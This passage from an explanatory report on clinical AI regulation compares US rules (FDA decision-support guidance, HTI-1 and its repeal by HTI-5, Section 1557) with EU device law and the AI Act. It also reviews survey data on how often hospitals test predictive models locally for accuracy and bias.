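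## What do regulators require, and what do hospitals check?

Hospitals largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a model, because most rules on clinical AI apply to the companies that sell it. None of the rules in this table includes a general requirement to look for unmeasured confounding or requires a hospital to validate a risk model on its own patients before using it.

| Rule | Who must comply | Duty to examine missing data? | Duty to examine local performance? |
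|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Makers of software that counts as a device | No general rule, but the regulator can ask | Not for hospitals |
| US health-IT rule HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software | No | Developers disclose local results or state that they have none |
| US anti-discrimination rule, Section 1557 | Hospitals and others with federal health funding | No | Only as part of "reasonable efforts" against discrimination |
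| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody | No | No, but it recommends local testing |
| EU device regulation | Manufacturers | Only as part of the clinical evaluation | Manufacturers follow performance after sale |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers, with some duties for hospitals | Yes, for developers | Hospitals monitor the system in use |

### When software counts as a device in the United States

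The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but in 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal. Models that read X-rays or ECGs are therefore devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that a risk score based on diagnoses and laboratory results can be exempt only if clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and don't mainly rely on them.

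This makes the clinician the main safeguard, but some errors are very hard for a clinician to see. A doctor who learns that a model treats asthma as protective in pneumonia may realise that something is wrong. However, the inputs of the PREDICT heart model omit earlier hypertension, and a doctor who reviews them may not think to ask about it. A doctor also cannot tell from a patient's missing lactate result that the developer labelled every untested patient as healthy.

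The FDA sets out its current interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency issued it without asking for public comment. The commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the text doesn't specifically mention AI. The 2022 version recommended that software show clinicians when inputs were missing or unexpected, which is the closest this guidance came to addressing missing data. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA now expects clear, accessible documentation from developers who want their software to stay outside the device definition. Such guidance states the agency's thinking and is not binding.

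A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The guidance covered whether a device's output was linked to the patient's condition, whether the software processed its inputs correctly, and whether the results were useful in the intended patients. Authorisation was already weak evidence that a device helps patients, and device makers have now lost a shared description of good evidence, although they must still satisfy the FDA that their products are safe and effective.

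The FDA's guidance on changes to AI devices, finalised in December 2024, lets a company submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. This is reasonable for frequent small updates, but the company does the testing and need not include patients from any particular hospital, so a hospital should still test an authorised update on its own patients.

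### A disclosure rule that is about to end

Hospitals need certified record software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required developers of that software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and external validation, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools.

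*Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), contains the text of the rule. Some of the attributes the rule lists concern local performance, such as how relevant the training data are to the place of use and how valid the tool is in local data. But a developer with no external or local results may mark these as unavailable. The list doesn't include how many values were missing, how the software fills them in, or which treatments the training patients received. A complete set of attributes could therefore leave out most of what a hospital needs to assess missing data and confounding.

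A new rule, HTI-5, removes both the disclosure and the risk-management requirements. The US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the date when most of the rule takes effect, so the old requirements formally stand until then. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it dropped the AI disclosures completely. According to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date or face certification audits of how they monitor a model's drift.

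Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' procurement and safety teams. The critics have the better argument, because the committee that decides whether to buy a model needs a description of its training data, even if a night nurse doesn't. The $1.55 billion the government expects to save is for the whole rule, so it doesn't measure what the disclosures cost.

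### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is the American rule that most directly binds hospitals. It covers providers that receive federal health funding, including Medicare payments, and its provision on decision-support tools has applied since 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). Besides machine learning, the provision covers tools such as flowcharts, formulas and calculators, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. It also applies to models that hospitals build for themselves.

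The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as it stood in February 2026, prohibits hospitals from discriminating through such tools. Hospitals also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

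The duty to check a model's inputs for traits such as age, sex and race covers nearly all clinical risk models, because almost every one uses age or sex. But checking inputs is a poor way to find the errors that hidden variables cause. The algorithm that used health costs to represent medical need did not have race as an input, so a hospital that checked only the inputs would have missed the racial disparity. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but someone has to discover the disparity first, and testing one group too little can hide it.

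"Reasonable efforts" is also a flexible standard. When the government issued the rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the developer had provided information about possible discrimination. After HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals may get less of that information.

### Voluntary guidance from the accreditor

In June 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. They published guidance that September. It is more specific about local testing than the federal rules, but Yoo, Ratican and colleagues emphasise in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is voluntary.

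According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, hospitals should ask vendors for bias data and model cards (the kind of disclosure that HTI-1 required), test tools on local data, audit them regularly for bias, and report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that monitoring should depend on how risky the tool is. Hospitals can develop the monitoring themselves or contract with a vendor for it, including the company that supplies their record system.

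Letting a vendor monitor its own model is convenient but risky. Epic reported much better performance for the first version of its sepsis model than independent researchers found, partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. A hospital that hires its vendor to monitor a model should at least choose the outcome definition itself and keep the data needed to repeat the analysis.

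The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, as 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* reports. The certification could give hospitals a commercial reason to test their models, but the hospitals that volunteer will probably be those that already test them.

### Which European date applies to which tool?

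The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the software is on the market. The evaluation can cover missing data and confounding, but the regulation requires no specific test for either.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed those duties to two dates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date depends on why the system counts as high-risk.

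| Clinical tool | Why it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software for triaging emergency patients | The Act lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services | The Act lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray classifier, sepsis alert or treatment recommender in class IIa or higher | It is a medical device that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
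| Forecast of bed occupancy | Normally not high-risk | No date |

If a triage model is also a medical device, a cautious developer would plan for the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. A model that a private hospital installs in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The Commission has also proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, which could further reduce the duties that apply to them directly.

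The Act's data requirements, which do not yet apply, address statisticians' concerns much more closely than anything in the American rules. Developers will have to examine their data for possible biases and identify gaps or shortcomings. The data must be sufficiently representative, as complete and free of errors as possible, and suited to the setting where people will use the system. Developers of systems that continue to learn after sale must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

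Under these provisions, a developer could still fill every gap in a dataset by imputation and call it complete, even if the assumption behind the imputation is wrong. The Act doesn't mention unmeasured confounding, although the term "bias" is broad enough to include some of its effects. Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, assign people to oversee them, and make sure that any input data the hospitals control are relevant and representative. A hospital could meet these duties without first validating the model on its own records.

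### Models in record systems and models hospitals build

American oversight also depends on who built a model and how it reaches the clinician.

| Who built it | HTI-1 disclosure, until 28 December | FDA review | Section 1557 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record company | Yes | Only if it counts as a device | Yes |
| Another company | Only if the record company supplies it | Only if it counts as a device | Yes |
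| The hospital itself | No, unless the record company supplies it | Rare in practice | Yes |

In the middle row, "supplied" means offered as part of the record company's certified product. ONC explains that a record company must disclose the attributes of another firm's model if it supplies the model in this way. It doesn't have to if the hospital buys the model separately, even when the model runs on data from the record system and its alerts appear on the same screen. Two alerts can therefore look identical to a nurse although the hospital has 31 attributes for one model and none for the other. From 28 December, record companies will no longer have to disclose anything about their own models either, so this difference will disappear.

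Hospitals that build their own models know their data and can see how the software handles missing values. But the same people may build and test the model, with no outside reviewer. In the EU, a hospital may make a device for its own use if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It must still follow the basic safety and performance requirements and document how it made the device, but it doesn't need an independent assessment. Without that assessment, the device also appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices.

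### What hospitals report doing

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Of those using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias.

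About 40% of all hospitals used models and tested their accuracy locally, while about 25% used models without this testing. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Hospitals that depend most on a vendor's claims therefore tend to be the least able to check them.

ONC's newer brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated it after introducing it. Testing has probably become more common, but a rise of 21 percentage points in one year is surprisingly large, and some of it may come from differences in how the two analyses counted answers. The gap in use remained wide, with 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital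 systems using predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

Both sets of figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated for accuracy" can describe very different tests. A hospital could have tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model using every score up to discharge, found a high AUROC and truthfully reported a local evaluation, even if the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted. The published categories also don't show whether anyone examined missing inputs or unrecorded outcomes. The share of hospitals that have tested a model for problems caused by hidden variables is therefore unknown, and probably well below 82%.

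### Who is left with the responsibility?

In the United States, most of the checking falls to the hospital that buys the model. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. This is sensible, but a hospital should add the questions about missing data, outcomes and treatments that the federal list omitted. A large health system can probably insist on such terms, but a small hospital has little bargaining power and may do better to negotiate jointly with other hospitals.

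Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override a model. It gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the reviewers were right each time, but it is a good reason to examine those cases. The figures became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.
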